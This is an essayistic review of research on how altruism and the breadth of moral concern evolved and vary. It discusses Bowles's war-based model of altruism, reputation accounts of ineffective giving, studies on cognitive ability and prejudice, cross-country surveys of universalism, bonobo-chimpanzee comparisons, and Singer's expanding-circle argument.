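The usual objection to theories of this kind is that human groups are too similar genetically for selection between them to matter, as the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, acknowledges. In 2009 Bowles tested this by calculating the highest cost an altruistic trait could have and still spread through war. His formula, slightly rearranged, is

c* = 4mS × (F / (1 − F) + 1/n)

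The largest loss, c*, is a proportion of a person's expected offspring. The share of all deaths due to war is m, and S measures how much altruists improve their group's chance of surviving a conflict. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them, and n is the number of adults in a group.

Bowles applied the formula to three Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, where researchers had data on both war deaths and genes. F was only 0.04 there, and he set S at 2. With that value, if one group has 10 percentage points fewer altruists than its opponent, its expected death rate in a conflict is one and a half times as high. The results were:

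| Group | Share of deaths due to war | Highest cost, 26 adults | Highest cost, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 | 0.015 |

These costs are high. Without conflict between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce the share of altruists in a group from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations. Even among the relatively peaceful Anbara, war could have offset a cost almost that large.

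The last column shows that part of the effect is not self-sacrifice, because in a group of 26 each fighter noticeably improves their own chance of being on the winning side. This private benefit accounts for nearly half of the highest cost, and it disappears in a very large group.

The value of S can determine whether a trait spreads. Bowles says there is no way to estimate it for hunter-gatherers, so 2 is an assumption. In one of his examples, a warrior has a 20% chance of dying in any war that the group wins, while non-fighters survive it, so the cost of being such a warrior is 0.2m. In groups of 26 with the Arnhem Land value of F, the highest cost at which the trait can spread is 0.64m if S is 2. Both figures are proportional to m, so more war would make the trait spread faster but would not affect whether it can spread. If S is below about 0.6, the trait cannot spread at any level of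 war. The amount of war determines whether a trait can spread only if the trait is also costly in peacetime, such as paying into the common pool.

### The dispute over ancestral war

Bowles estimated from 15 archaeological entries and eight ethnographic studies that war caused about 14% of deaths among hunter-gatherers. The archaeological figures range from none of the deaths at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a burial site in Nubia, while another site nearby has 3%. The figures vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular time or place.

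The evidence could overstate or understate deaths in war. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish reports of violent graves, and they often cannot tell whether a victim died in a war or in a quarrel at home. Many mobile hunter-gatherers did not bury their dead, so cemeteries may overrepresent settled people. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on a skeleton. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone. Bowles discusses all these problems. His sample is also rather recent. Ten of the 15 archaeological entries are less than 8,500 years old, and a trait that evolved through war would have needed conflict over a much longer period.

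Anthropologists who studied living or recent foragers got a more peaceful picture. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, examined 21 societies drawn systematically from a standard cross-cultural sample. Lone individuals carried out more than half of the lethal attacks. Almost two thirds of the cases were accidents, disputes between families, executions within a group, or killings with personal motives, such as competition over a particular woman. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the violence was homicide and presented this as evidence against Bowles.

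Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that he had never claimed that war was prevalent in such societies. He had instead asked whether groups killed each other often enough to affect evolution, and that could be so even if most killings were personal. The two sides also count different things. In a society with seven murders and three raids that each kill five people, raids are a minority of the violent events but cause 15 of the 22 deaths. The formula uses the share of all deaths that are due to war, which neither count gives.

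Still, Fry and Söderberg's choice of societies challenges Bowles's 14% average. Bowles could include only populations with existing estimates of war deaths, and he accepts that this may exaggerate the total. He included settled populations because people in resource-rich areas were probably settled, at least for part of the year, even before farming. If most of our ancestors instead lived in small, mobile bands, his average is probably too high.

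In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki argues that the debate is heated because many people assume that whether our ancestors were peaceful or warlike would reveal something important about people today. The simulation gives little support to that assumption, because the same rules produced both a peaceful population and a warlike one. The evidence supports something close to Bowles's conclusion that lethal conflict may have been common enough, for many groups and for long periods, to favour altruism that put the individual at a disadvantage. It does not establish that altruism evolved this way.

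### Do people behave like the model?

If group selection made people parochial altruists, their behaviour today should show traces of it. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism*, derived three predictions and compared them with laboratory experiments. People should help their own group whether or not they expect anything back. They should be willing to accept a loss to attack outsiders who have not provoked them, even when they gain nothing by it. Finally, those who help their own group most should be the most aggressive towards others. Yamagishi and Mifune found no support for unconditional help, mostly negative evidence on unprovoked aggression, and mixed evidence on the link between helping and aggression.

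They were defending a rival theory, but experiments on minimal groups largely support them. In dictator games, people stopped favouring their own group when the recipient could not know that they belonged to it, and in other games players put much more money into helping insiders than into harming outsiders. De Dreu (2022), whose oxytocin experiments made parochial altruism widely known, also describes cooperation that is limited to the group and only sometimes comes with competition against outsiders.

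The mixed evidence on the link between helping and aggression is the least damaging to Choi and Bowles's model. In their simulation both traits become common together, but children inherit them separately, so the most generous people need not be the most hostile. The lack of unprovoked aggression is a bigger problem, because simulated parochials are hostile to any other group even without being threatened, while real people seem to be more selective. It therefore does little to help the model if defenders reply that laboratory groups rarely threaten each other.

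Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, or that any gene could produce such complex behaviour. They also note that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override parochialism. Their simulation shows only that war and altruism could have evolved together if people had inherited tendencies of this kind, so it does not rule out Yamagishi's theory.

### Why helpers might ignore totals

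Conflict between groups could explain whom people help, but not why shoppers in Atlanta offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020), in *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism*, attribute this to social rewards, which they argue depend on clearly defined behaviour that is easy to observe. Helping can improve a person's reputation, and people often prefer partners with a good reputation, as Raihani and Power (2021) point out in *No good deed goes unpunished*. The good a charitable gift does is usually much harder for other people to observe than the gift itself.

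Observers also need to agree with one another. Suppose a villager decides that a neighbour's gift was wasted and refuses to work with her. If everyone else thinks she was generous, he looks petty, which may damage his reputation. It is safer to reward whatever everyone can recognise as help.

A donor who can save either one life or ten with the same $100 will then get the same praise either way. Finding out which charity is better takes time and brings no reward. In the notation used earlier, b is about 0 for the reputation earned by helping strangers, however many benefit. But when a parent helps a child, the return to the parent's genes rises with the benefit B in Hamilton's rule. A parent who ignored how well a medicine worked would have fewer surviving children. The theory therefore predicts that people will pay attention to results when they help themselves or their relatives, but not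 when they help strangers.

Burum and colleagues tested this in five experiments. In two of them, participants were more sensitive to efficacy, meaning how much good their money would do, when helping themselves or their families than when giving to charity. An inability to grasp numbers is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would also affect how people spend money on themselves. In the other three experiments, participants' rewards for helpers did not depend on efficacy or on other things that are hard to observe, such as the amount donated.

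Other research supports the claim that donors face little pressure to be effective. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, describe experiments by Jonathan Berman and colleagues on a choice between cancer research and arthritis research. Participants read that arthritis research was more effective, but most still thought a donor should support cancer research, which has more emotional appeal. Most also thought that the president of a medical research centre, given the same choice, should choose arthritis research. Schubert and Caviola add that people rarely disapprove of donors who give effectively, but don't give them much credit for it either.

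### Objections to the reputation account

The difficulty of observing results, one part of the theory, cannot directly explain why participants in the medical research experiment excused the donor. They had the same information about effectiveness in both cases but used it only when judging the president. Schubert and Caviola suggest that people see charity as optional and therefore feel that donors are free to help however they like. Burum and colleagues could answer that this norm arose because results used to be hard to check. That is plausible, but evidence that people ignore effectiveness even when they can see it doesn't test whether the norm arose this way.

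Responsibility could also explain why people are more careful when they help themselves or their families. A parent may be the only person who can help a child, whereas a donor is one of thousands. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) describes preliminary research in which people felt more obliged to be effective when nobody else could help. A fair test would compare a relative many people could help with a stranger who depends on a single donor.

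Observers may also reward more than whether someone helped. In *The Sacrifice Halo*, a Harvard dissertation with 11 studies, Nemirow (2022) found that people admired volunteers both for the hours they gave and for the number of families they fed. They also praised generous donations more than small ones, even when they considered a single donor. This conflicts with the finding by Burum and colleagues that rewards don't depend on the amount donated. The difference may come from how visible the amount was or how the researchers asked about it, but the conflict makes it less convincing that observers reward only whether someone helped.

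Nemirow's explanation is that sacrifice reveals character. Someone who gives up a weekend for strangers is probably a good person to have as a friend, whether or not the weekend achieved much. In one study, participants judged candidates for "Recycler of the Month" and "Employee of the Month". They gave credit for extra hours only to the recyclers, and gave results more weight when judging the employees. They also saw less efficient employees as less competent, but didn't judge recyclers this way. This theory is still about reputation, and it also implies that donors have little reason to maximise the good they do.

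Observers responded to effectiveness when a comparison made it obvious. Nemirow's participants praised effective donors more than ineffective ones only when they saw the two together, and even then the difference was small compared with the praise for giving at all. They thought less of a donor who had knowingly rejected a better option. Side-by-side comparison had a similar effect in the study of charities' administrative costs. The difficulty of judging one gift in isolation, rather than an evolved rule about whom to praise, may therefore explain some of the missing reward for effectiveness.

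Some insensitivity has simpler causes. Caviola, Schubert and Greene report that ordinary people think the best charities for the global poor are about 1.5 times as effective as typical ones, while experts put the figure at about 100. A donor who believes the difference is small has little reason to compare charities. They also suggest that people value lives using mental mechanisms that evolved for goods such as food, where each additional unit soon adds much less value. If that were the cause, people should be just as insensitive when they help themselves, but Burum and colleagues found that they were not.

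Natural selection may also never have had the opportunity to favor concern that grows in proportion to the number of people in need. In a group of 78 people, nobody could have saved thousands of strangers, so a mutation that made concern grow in proportion to such numbers would not have affected how many offspring anyone had. Burum and colleagues leave open whether the insensitivity evolved through genes or culture. Their experiments measure what people do today, and people could have learned during their lifetimes which gifts earn praise.

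### Private returns and total welfare

Group loyalty and reputation can also work together. Dorison and Kteily ran five preregistered experiments with 7,534 participants and found that concern for their group's reputation can narrow the difference between how American partisans feel about large-scale suffering and large-scale benefits. In some cases the difference almost disappeared. Participants could evidently tell good news from bad, but they weighed what it meant for their side against what it meant for everyone affected.

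In both evolutionary accounts, a trait spreads because it benefits the helper or the helper's group, and what benefits them can be very different from what is best for everyone. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the warlike state has far more altruists, but its people are worse off. If all groups are alike, Choi and Bowles's figures imply an average gain per person, before accounting for deaths, of about 0.015 in the peaceful state, mostly from contact with other groups, and about 0.009 in the warlike one, mostly from the common pool. The warlike population persists because a group that gave up its fighters would risk losing its land to its neighbours. Donors are in a milder version of the same position, because a gift that saves ten lives may earn no more gratitude from the people around them than one that saves a single life.

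## Whether greater cognitive ability goes with wider concern

Neither evolutionary account depends on how intelligent our ancestors were, but intelligence could still have widened concern as a side effect. Someone who can picture a famine on another continent, or notice that they would object to being treated as they treat foreigners, might come to care about more people. If so, more intelligent people should show wider concern than less intelligent people, and the same might be true of societies and species.

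People who do well on one kind of intelligence test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as logic puzzles. Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for whatever the tests have in common. Breadth of concern is harder to measure, and most studies of individuals use substitutes for it, such as dislike of other groups, answers to questionnaires about values, or judgements about imaginary accidents.

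### Ability and prejudice

In 1950 Theodor Adorno and his colleagues reported that the most ethnocentric people they studied, those most hostile to other ethnic groups, were on average less intelligent than the least ethnocentric. *Does lower cognitive ability predict greater prejudice?* (Dhont and Hodson, 2014) argues that psychologists then neglected the subject for decades, partly because education or social class might explain the pattern. It cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.30 between ability and prejudice, but in only 1,409 people. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) pooled 23 studies with 27,011 participants and found a correlation of −0.19. At that correlation, if both traits follow a bell curve, the person with higher cognitive ability in a random pair would be the less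 prejudiced one about 56% of the time.

Studies that follow people from childhood are more informative, because an adult's opinions cannot have caused their childhood test scores. Hodson and Busseri, in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, analysed two British data sets with 15,874 people who had taken intelligence tests at age 10 or 11 and answered questions about race in their early thirties. Children with higher scores tended to become less racist adults, with an average correlation of about −0.22, and the link remained after adjustment for education and social class. Something else, such as their parents, could still have influenced both their scores and their opinions.

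Social conservatism accounted for much of the link. Dhont and Hodson argue that people who find complexity difficult are more likely to feel threatened by change and therefore prefer ideologies that promise order and tradition. In their account, these ideologies make unfamiliar groups look dangerous.

Nearly all of this research relies on what people say about their own attitudes, and people with greater cognitive ability may be better at hiding prejudice. Dhont and Hodson doubt that this explains the results, because the pattern also appears in young children. In one study, white children who had more trouble grasping that a short, wide glass can hold as much water as a tall, thin one rated Black children more negatively. The participants were also all Westerners, which is a more serious limitation.

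### The choice of out-groups

Research on prejudice has mostly covered attitudes toward ethnic minorities, gay people, women and the elderly. *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) used a more varied list of groups. In its data, 5,914 Americans rated 24 groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) and took a ten-word vocabulary test.

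People with higher and lower cognitive ability scores showed about the same amount of bias overall, but towards different groups, according to PsyPost's *Cognitive ability varies, but prejudice is universal* (2016). People with lower scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional, such as atheists and gay people, and towards groups people do not choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were colder towards Christians, the military and big business.

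This refutes the claim that intelligence protects people from prejudice in general. But "about the same amount" depends on which groups the survey included. With more minorities and fewer conservative institutions, people with lower scores would have looked more biased. Brandt also acknowledges that a vocabulary test is an incomplete measure of ability.

The thermometer is a poor guide to moral concern. Stewart-Williams points out in *Intelligence and Prejudice* that Brandt and Crawford define prejudice as any negative evaluation of a group, whether or not it is justified. Someone who feels cold towards big business may think that it does harm, but would still call an ambulance for an executive. People can leave the army or change their religion, so disliking these groups is partly a judgement about what their members have chosen to do or believe. Coldness towards an ethnic group, which nobody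 chooses to be born into, is closer to what people usually mean by narrow concern. Brandt and Crawford's results therefore do not show whether more able people would refuse to help as many others as less able people would.

### Moral values

In two studies with 1,320 participants in total, Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found that people who did better on tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tended to endorse moral values less strongly. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people care more, if caring more also strengthens the values people say they hold. The studies used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements grow out of a few basic intuitions. It measures how strongly people endorse care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according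 to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity.

People with higher general intelligence endorsed all six values less strongly. In the first study the coefficient was −0.19 for care and equality together and −0.24 for the other four. The second study, which was preregistered, gave almost the same figures. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical thinking weakens intuitive moral reactions. Similarly, a lesson about bias reduced gifts to Rokia, though that experiment is weak evidence. It may also be that less able people agree more readily with any questionnaire statement, which would make them appear to hold every value more strongly.

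The questionnaire measures how much importance people attach to care, but not whom they care for. A mother who would do anything for her children and nothing for anyone else could score highly. Weaker care would lower the weight w that a person gives to everybody, while weaker loyalty would bring the weights given to insiders and outsiders closer together. People with greater cognitive ability could therefore be both less caring and more impartial, which is compatible with Zakharin and Bates's results.

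A much larger study, *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024), found a different pattern in the test results of 15,552 Australian job applicants. Those with higher general intelligence put more emphasis on benevolence, which in this questionnaire means the welfare of people one knows well, and on universalism, the welfare of all people and of nature. They put less emphasis on security, tradition and conformity.

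Hedrih (2024) reports in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* that the links between cognitive ability and personal values were all weak. The links with benevolence and universalism came entirely from verbal ability, which depends heavily on education, and not from the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems. The participants were also job applicants, who have a reason to seem kind, and abler applicants may be better at working out what an employer wants to hear.

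In both the British and Australian results, people with greater cognitive ability attach less importance to tradition and authority, which also fits the research on prejudice. The results conflict on how much importance they attach to care. The evidence that intelligence weakens people's attachment to their group's traditions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them care more, or less, about other people.

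### Sacrificing one to save several

Psychologists have also studied how people weigh numbers of lives. In a trolley dilemma, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone sacrifices another person to stop it. Approving the sacrifice is a consequentialist judgement, one based on the outcome. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people reject the sacrifice because of a quick emotional reaction, and approve it when slower reasoning overrides that reaction. If so, people who reason better might approve it more often.

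Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested whether more intelligent people make more consequentialist moral judgements. Across three studies, 675 participants judged a series of dilemmas. The 421 Belgian students also had 12 minutes to solve up to 45 logic problems, and the 254 North Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test. The combined correlation between intelligence and consequentialist judgement was −0.02. The data supported no relationship about seven times more strongly than the positive one the researchers had expected, although this ratio ranged from under 3 to about 200 under different statistical assumptions. Results also differed between the three studies, so a small link under some conditions remains possible.

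Some earlier studies found that people who did well on riddles with a tempting but wrong answer made more consequentialist judgements. Solving these riddles takes both ability and a willingness to stop and think. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that only the willingness matters, perhaps because taking longer to answer lets a first emotional reaction fade.

The dilemmas measure whether people will accept harm to one person for the sake of several. They are a poor measure of concern for the several, because someone who cares little about anyone may also find the sacrifice easy. In the studies that Bostyn and colleagues cite, people with more empathic concern were less willing to approve the sacrifice. Participants also gave up nothing themselves, and the numbers of people at stake were small enough for anyone to compare. Bostyn and colleagues add that intelligence might still be related to impartial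 beneficence, the view that people should help everyone equally, even when that means giving something up themselves.

### Ability, schooling and upbringing

Even a perfect measure of concern would not show whether greater cognitive ability causes wider concern. *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, a study of 24,140 people in Britain, links childhood disadvantage to both lower cognitive ability in adulthood and less trust in other people. Researchers who ignored childhood disadvantage would attribute some of its effects to differences in intelligence.

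Researchers can adjust for background and education, but the right adjustment depends on what causes what, and the same data can fit different causal explanations. If clever children stay at school longer and school widens their concern, adjusting for education removes part of the real effect of intelligence. But if parents' wealth causes both longer schooling and wider concern, failing to adjust exaggerates the effect of intelligence.

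Imprecise tests cause the opposite problem, because they make correlations look smaller than they are. The observed correlation is roughly

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that a test contains no random error. If both tests have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of −0.27 will appear as −0.19. This could make the link between ability and prejudice somewhat stronger than it seems, but it can't turn a correlation of −0.02 into a large one.

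Education may also affect what intelligent people believe. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study in which more years of schooling strengthened the link between parents' intelligence and their rejection of traditional norms. More intelligent students may adopt the views of the educated people around them more quickly. If so, the most intelligent people in a country where the educated hold different views might be no more universalist than anyone else.

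### Sixty countries

The 60-country survey by Cappelen and colleagues allows a rough test of this idea. It included no intelligence test, so a college degree is a distant substitute. The questions were part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll, which interviewed nationally representative samples, almost entirely by telephone. Each respondent answered two randomly chosen questions from the five about in-groups, and the one about compatriots and foreigners. Cappelen and colleagues averaged the domestic and foreign results into a universalism score, the share that went to the more distant person.

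In rich Western countries, people with a college degree were more universalist than other people, as the researchers had predicted from earlier Western studies. In low- and middle-income countries, graduates were less universalist, and in rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea, there was no clear difference. Living in a big city also went with more universalism in the West and less in poorer countries. If education widened concern simply by training people to think, its effect should have the same direction everywhere. Either Western education teaches something that education elsewhere does not, or different kinds of people go to college and move to cities in different parts of the world.

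Average universalism ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but nationality accounted for only 8.4% of the variation between respondents. In almost all countries, women were more universalist than men and younger people more than older people. An 80-year-old gave the more distant person about 5 percentage points less than a 20-year-old did.

Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24, just short of statistical significance). This contradicts a popular theory that people in rich nations are unusually impartial. The negative link came entirely from divisions between people in the same country, where the correlation was −0.43. Between compatriots and foreigners it was −0.01. Other features of a society predicted universalism better, particularly after adjustment for income:

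| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | After adjusting for income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Marriage between cousins | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Close-knit extended families among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Reliance on irrigation among ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |

These patterns fit the theory that people learn the kind of altruism their economy rewards. Where people work and trade mainly with relatives, or depend on neighbours to maintain irrigation channels, they benefit from being loyal to those people. This explanation doesn't require any difference in cognitive ability. But religion, family structure and farming are closely connected, so the table can't show which of them matters, if any does.

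Cappelen and colleagues examined democracy more closely by comparing age groups within countries. In some countries the young have spent more of their lives under democracy than the old, and in others less. Age groups with more experience of democracy were more universalist. Each additional point on a ten-point scale of democracy, averaged over a lifetime, was associated with giving the distant person a share 0.38 percentage points larger. A whole life in a full democracy rather than a complete autocracy would therefore add slightly less than 4 percentage points.

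The researchers also compared 2,741 migrants from different countries who lived in the same country. Those from more democratic countries were more universalist towards strangers in their new country, but it was not clear that they treated compatriots and foreigners more equally.

The link with democracy across age groups depends on a correction to the data. Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents, who had apparently misunderstood the question or had their answers recorded backwards. They did so because, among people who gave the stranger more than half, those who gave the most were the least likely to report having helped a stranger in the past month. Without the reversal, most of the findings hardly changed, but the link across age groups was no longer significant. The researchers had also not preregistered their analyses of people's experience of democracy,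 and they call the evidence tentative.

### Does the survey measure universalism?

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, raise several objections to this method. Most concern an earlier American survey, in which participants had to assume both recipients had the same income. The same income buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so an American who wanted to treat two people equally might give the American more. The 60-country survey largely avoided this problem by specifying that both recipients had the same standard of living.

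It did not remove differences in social position. A standard of living that is ordinary in Ethiopia would mean severe poverty in the United States. An Ethiopian who imagines a foreigner living at that standard may pity them and give more, while an American may imagine a foreigner who is well off by the standards of their own country and give less. This could make poor countries look more universalist than they are, and rich ones less. But it affects only the question about foreigners, and the negative link with national income came from the domestic questions.

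Another objection applies to both surveys. A "random stranger" may belong to the in-group. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so a Christian who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American will usually be dividing it between two Christians. Suppose this person gives a non-Christian half the weight of a Christian. The expected weight of the random American is then

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

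Under the logarithmic formula used earlier, the fellow Christian should get 1/1.85, or 54%, of the money. If the stranger were definitely not Christian, the 54% would rise to 67%. The question therefore fails to measure most of this person's favouritism, and misses more of it in countries where nearly everybody has the same religion. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne recommend saying that the stranger is not a member of the group.

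The problem is serious for the questions about religion and ethnic background, but hardly matters for those about family, friends and neighbours. It also can't explain why China and India scored so low. In both countries, a random person "from anywhere in the world" has a fair chance of being a compatriot, which should push answers towards an equal split.

The survey answers have a modest link with behaviour, though the behaviour is also self-reported. Within countries, people who always divided the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had recently helped a stranger than people who gave everything to the nearer person.

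### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Comparisons between species can cover much larger differences in social behaviour. Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, and neither is clearly more intelligent than the other. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Bonobos often spend long periods with neighbouring groups, and *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) documents how they cooperate.

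The bonobos studied at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo spent a fifth of a two-year period in the company of another group. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that 10% of more than 3,700 grooming sessions were between members of different groups, as were 15% of the alliances formed to attack a third individual and 6% of the occasions when bonobos shared food. Bonobos that cooperated more within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with outsiders, whereas in the simulation by Choi and Bowles altruism spread only together with hostility.

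The contrast between bonobos and chimpanzees is a matter of degree. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* reports that meetings between bonobo groups can also become violent, although intense aggression is rarer than among chimpanzees. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, bonobos have raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol when they meet other groups. But *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* found that bonobos formed fewer alliances when outsiders were present, which one would not expect if the alliances served to defend the group.

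Researchers usually explain the difference by ecology. Hostility brings greater benefits where a group can keep others away from its food and the stronger side can expect to win. Experiments with captive apes suggest that temperament matters more than skill. Bonobos did better than chimpanzees at tasks in which two animals had to work together for food, especially when one could take it all. However, *The founder sociality hypothesis* notes that chimpanzees performed more like bonobos with a partner they tolerated well. They evidently could cooperate but often lacked the motivation. This evidence is uncertain, since *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* describes research on which species is more tolerant and cooperative as mixed and sometimes contradictory.

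Chimpanzees and bonobos have roughly similar cognitive ability but treat outsiders very differently. Because their abilities are so similar, comparing them can't rule out an effect of ability on how animals treat outsiders. AFP's *Good neighbors* (2023) notes that chimpanzees use tools more often than bonobos in the wild. If tool use were the measure of intelligence, the more intelligent species would be the more hostile one, but two species are too few to establish a link between intelligence and hostility.

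### The human exception

Humans are the strongest case for a link between cognitive ability and wider concern, because they are the most capable species and show the widest known concern. Some send money to people on other continents whom they will never meet, and others spend their careers trying to save frogs from extinction. No other animal is known to do anything similar.

Humans' wider concern is surely due in part to their greater cognitive ability. A chimpanzee cannot worry about a drought a thousand miles away, because it cannot learn that the drought exists. Intelligence makes wide concern possible and gives people the means to act on it, such as shipping and bank transfers. The same abilities also let people organise wars that kill millions, whereas chimpanzees kill their neighbours a few at a time.

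It is harder to tell from a single species whether greater intelligence also makes people want to help. Humans differ from other apes in language, trade, law and religion as well as in intelligence, and any of these could have led people to cooperate with strangers. Adding more people to the comparison with apes doesn't solve the problem, because they all share the same evolutionary history. Comparisons among living people are more useful, and they show no consistent tendency for the most able to care most widely. The concern of many societies has also widened within a few centuries, too fast for the evolution of greater intelligence to be the cause.

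## Whether reasoning widens concern, and whether it should

Britons who turned against slavery in the eighteenth century had heard different arguments from their great-grandparents, though they were probably no cleverer. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) argues that reasoning tends to widen concern, whatever people first wanted from it. He compares it to an escalator, which someone may step on intending to go a few metres and then find hard to get off before the end. People who cut notches in sticks only wanted to keep count, but the logic of numbers led their descendants to fractions and square roots. Singer thinks ethics grew similarly from help between relatives and the exchange of favours.

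### Singer's argument

The argument starts with people who live in a group and can talk. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining why. A woman who takes nuts that others have gathered, but forbids them to take hers, will have to say why the two cases differ. "It benefits me" will not persuade the others, so she needs a reason they could accept, such as that good warriors deserve more food. If she is a warrior, this reason may be self-serving, but it also commits her to letting anyone who fights as well have as much, and to accepting less when her own skill declines.

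Singer then moves from requiring reasons to be impartial in form to giving everyone's interests equal weight. This is his most ambitious step, because many other rules are also impartial in form, such as "everyone should look after themselves" and "never lie". Singer asks why a group should adopt such a rule. If the answer is that it would make everyone better off, the group is already weighing everyone's interests. If the speaker merely likes the rule, that is one preference among many. The remaining answer is that the rule is true regardless of how it affects anyone, and Singer finds such moral truths too mysterious to rely on.

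Singer's last step is to extend concern beyond the group. If neither "because it is me" nor "because it is my village" is a justification, he sees no reason why "because it is my society" should be one. He applies the same reasoning beyond humanity, to every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He stops there because a tree or a mountain feels nothing, so nothing anyone does can matter to it.

But the woman with the nuts had to satisfy only her own tribe. A rule can be acceptable to everyone inside a group and terrible for people outside it. Singer quotes a biblical law that let Israelites buy slaves from the surrounding nations but not treat fellow Israelites as slaves. He answers that people who reject favouritism between individuals hold a principle that also condemns favouritism between groups, and that sooner or later some of them will notice.

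That works against someone who claims that only their own society matters, but less well against someone who says that every society should put its own members first, since this rule treats all societies alike. Singer accepts a similar rule for families, letting parents do more for their own children as long as they regard other parents' duties as equally important. To reject the rule for societies, he has to show that it would be worse for everyone taken together. This requires evidence about its effects as well as the earlier step about equal weight, which relied on his doubts about independent moral truths. In a preface to the 2011 edition, he writes that he is now more open to objective truth in ethics, which weakens this reason for dismissing rival principles.

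### A belief that selection would not favour

Singer later added an argument about where moral beliefs come from, in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012). It concerns the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, which holds that people should give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless that good is smaller or they are less able to know it or bring it about.

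Natural selection would have made parents believe that they should put their children first whether or not this is true, so the strength of the belief is poor evidence for it. Selection would not have favoured a belief in universal benevolence, because ancestors who acted on it would have spent time and food on strangers and left fewer descendants. Bramble (2017) explains in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude this belief is better explained as a by-product of reasoning. People evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and it then let them discover truths that did not help them survive.

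Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that if an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection, since animals that enjoyed injury would have been unlikely to survive. Yet a principle that tells people to weigh everyone's good equally is useless until they know what is good or bad for anyone, and the belief that suffering is bad is the obvious starting point.

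Bramble replies that early creatures may have disliked pain because it really is bad, and that natural selection then favoured those for whom injury happened to be painful. He admits that the feeling of pain and the dislike of it could instead have evolved together, and rejects this mainly because pain seems to deserve our hatred. But pain would probably seem that way whichever account is correct, so Kahane's objection stands.

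In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a discussion of the paper of the same title, Crisp (2025) points out that pure egoism passes the same test as universal benevolence, because selection would be expected to favour people who care about themselves and their relatives, not people who think they have reason to promote only their own good. Crisp now finds egoism less secure than impartial benevolence, but for other reasons, including doubts about whether anyone has a self that persists through time.

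A belief that selection did not produce need not have come from reasoning. Belief in lifelong celibacy also reduces the number of a person's descendants, and religious teaching explains its spread well enough. Universal benevolence could have spread in the same way. In the 60-country survey, universalism was higher where more people were Christian, and it was associated with having a college degree only in the West. This pattern fits teaching at least as well as reasoning.

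### Reasoning in defence of the group

David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning that people can use it to work out how to get what they want but not to decide what to want. Singer concedes that people reason quite a lot about how to further their own and their families' interests, and that virtually nobody gives strangers' interests as much consideration. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments. If so, people who reason alone will mostly find support for what they already believe.

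This damages Singer's argument less than it seems to, because the argument depends on public debate, where opponents can attack a weak excuse. Singer cites Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States. Myrdal observed that people who had to defend their treatment of Black Americans in open discussion kept encountering principles about all human beings, because both sides shared those principles.

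People can also accept such a principle but restrict whom it covers. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe a manual that instructed teachers in Nazi Germany to teach the Golden Rule, but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". Still, they see a sort of acknowledgment of wider concern in propaganda that calls people vermin, because nobody would need to deny a victim's humanity if the audience thought that human beings as such deserved nothing.

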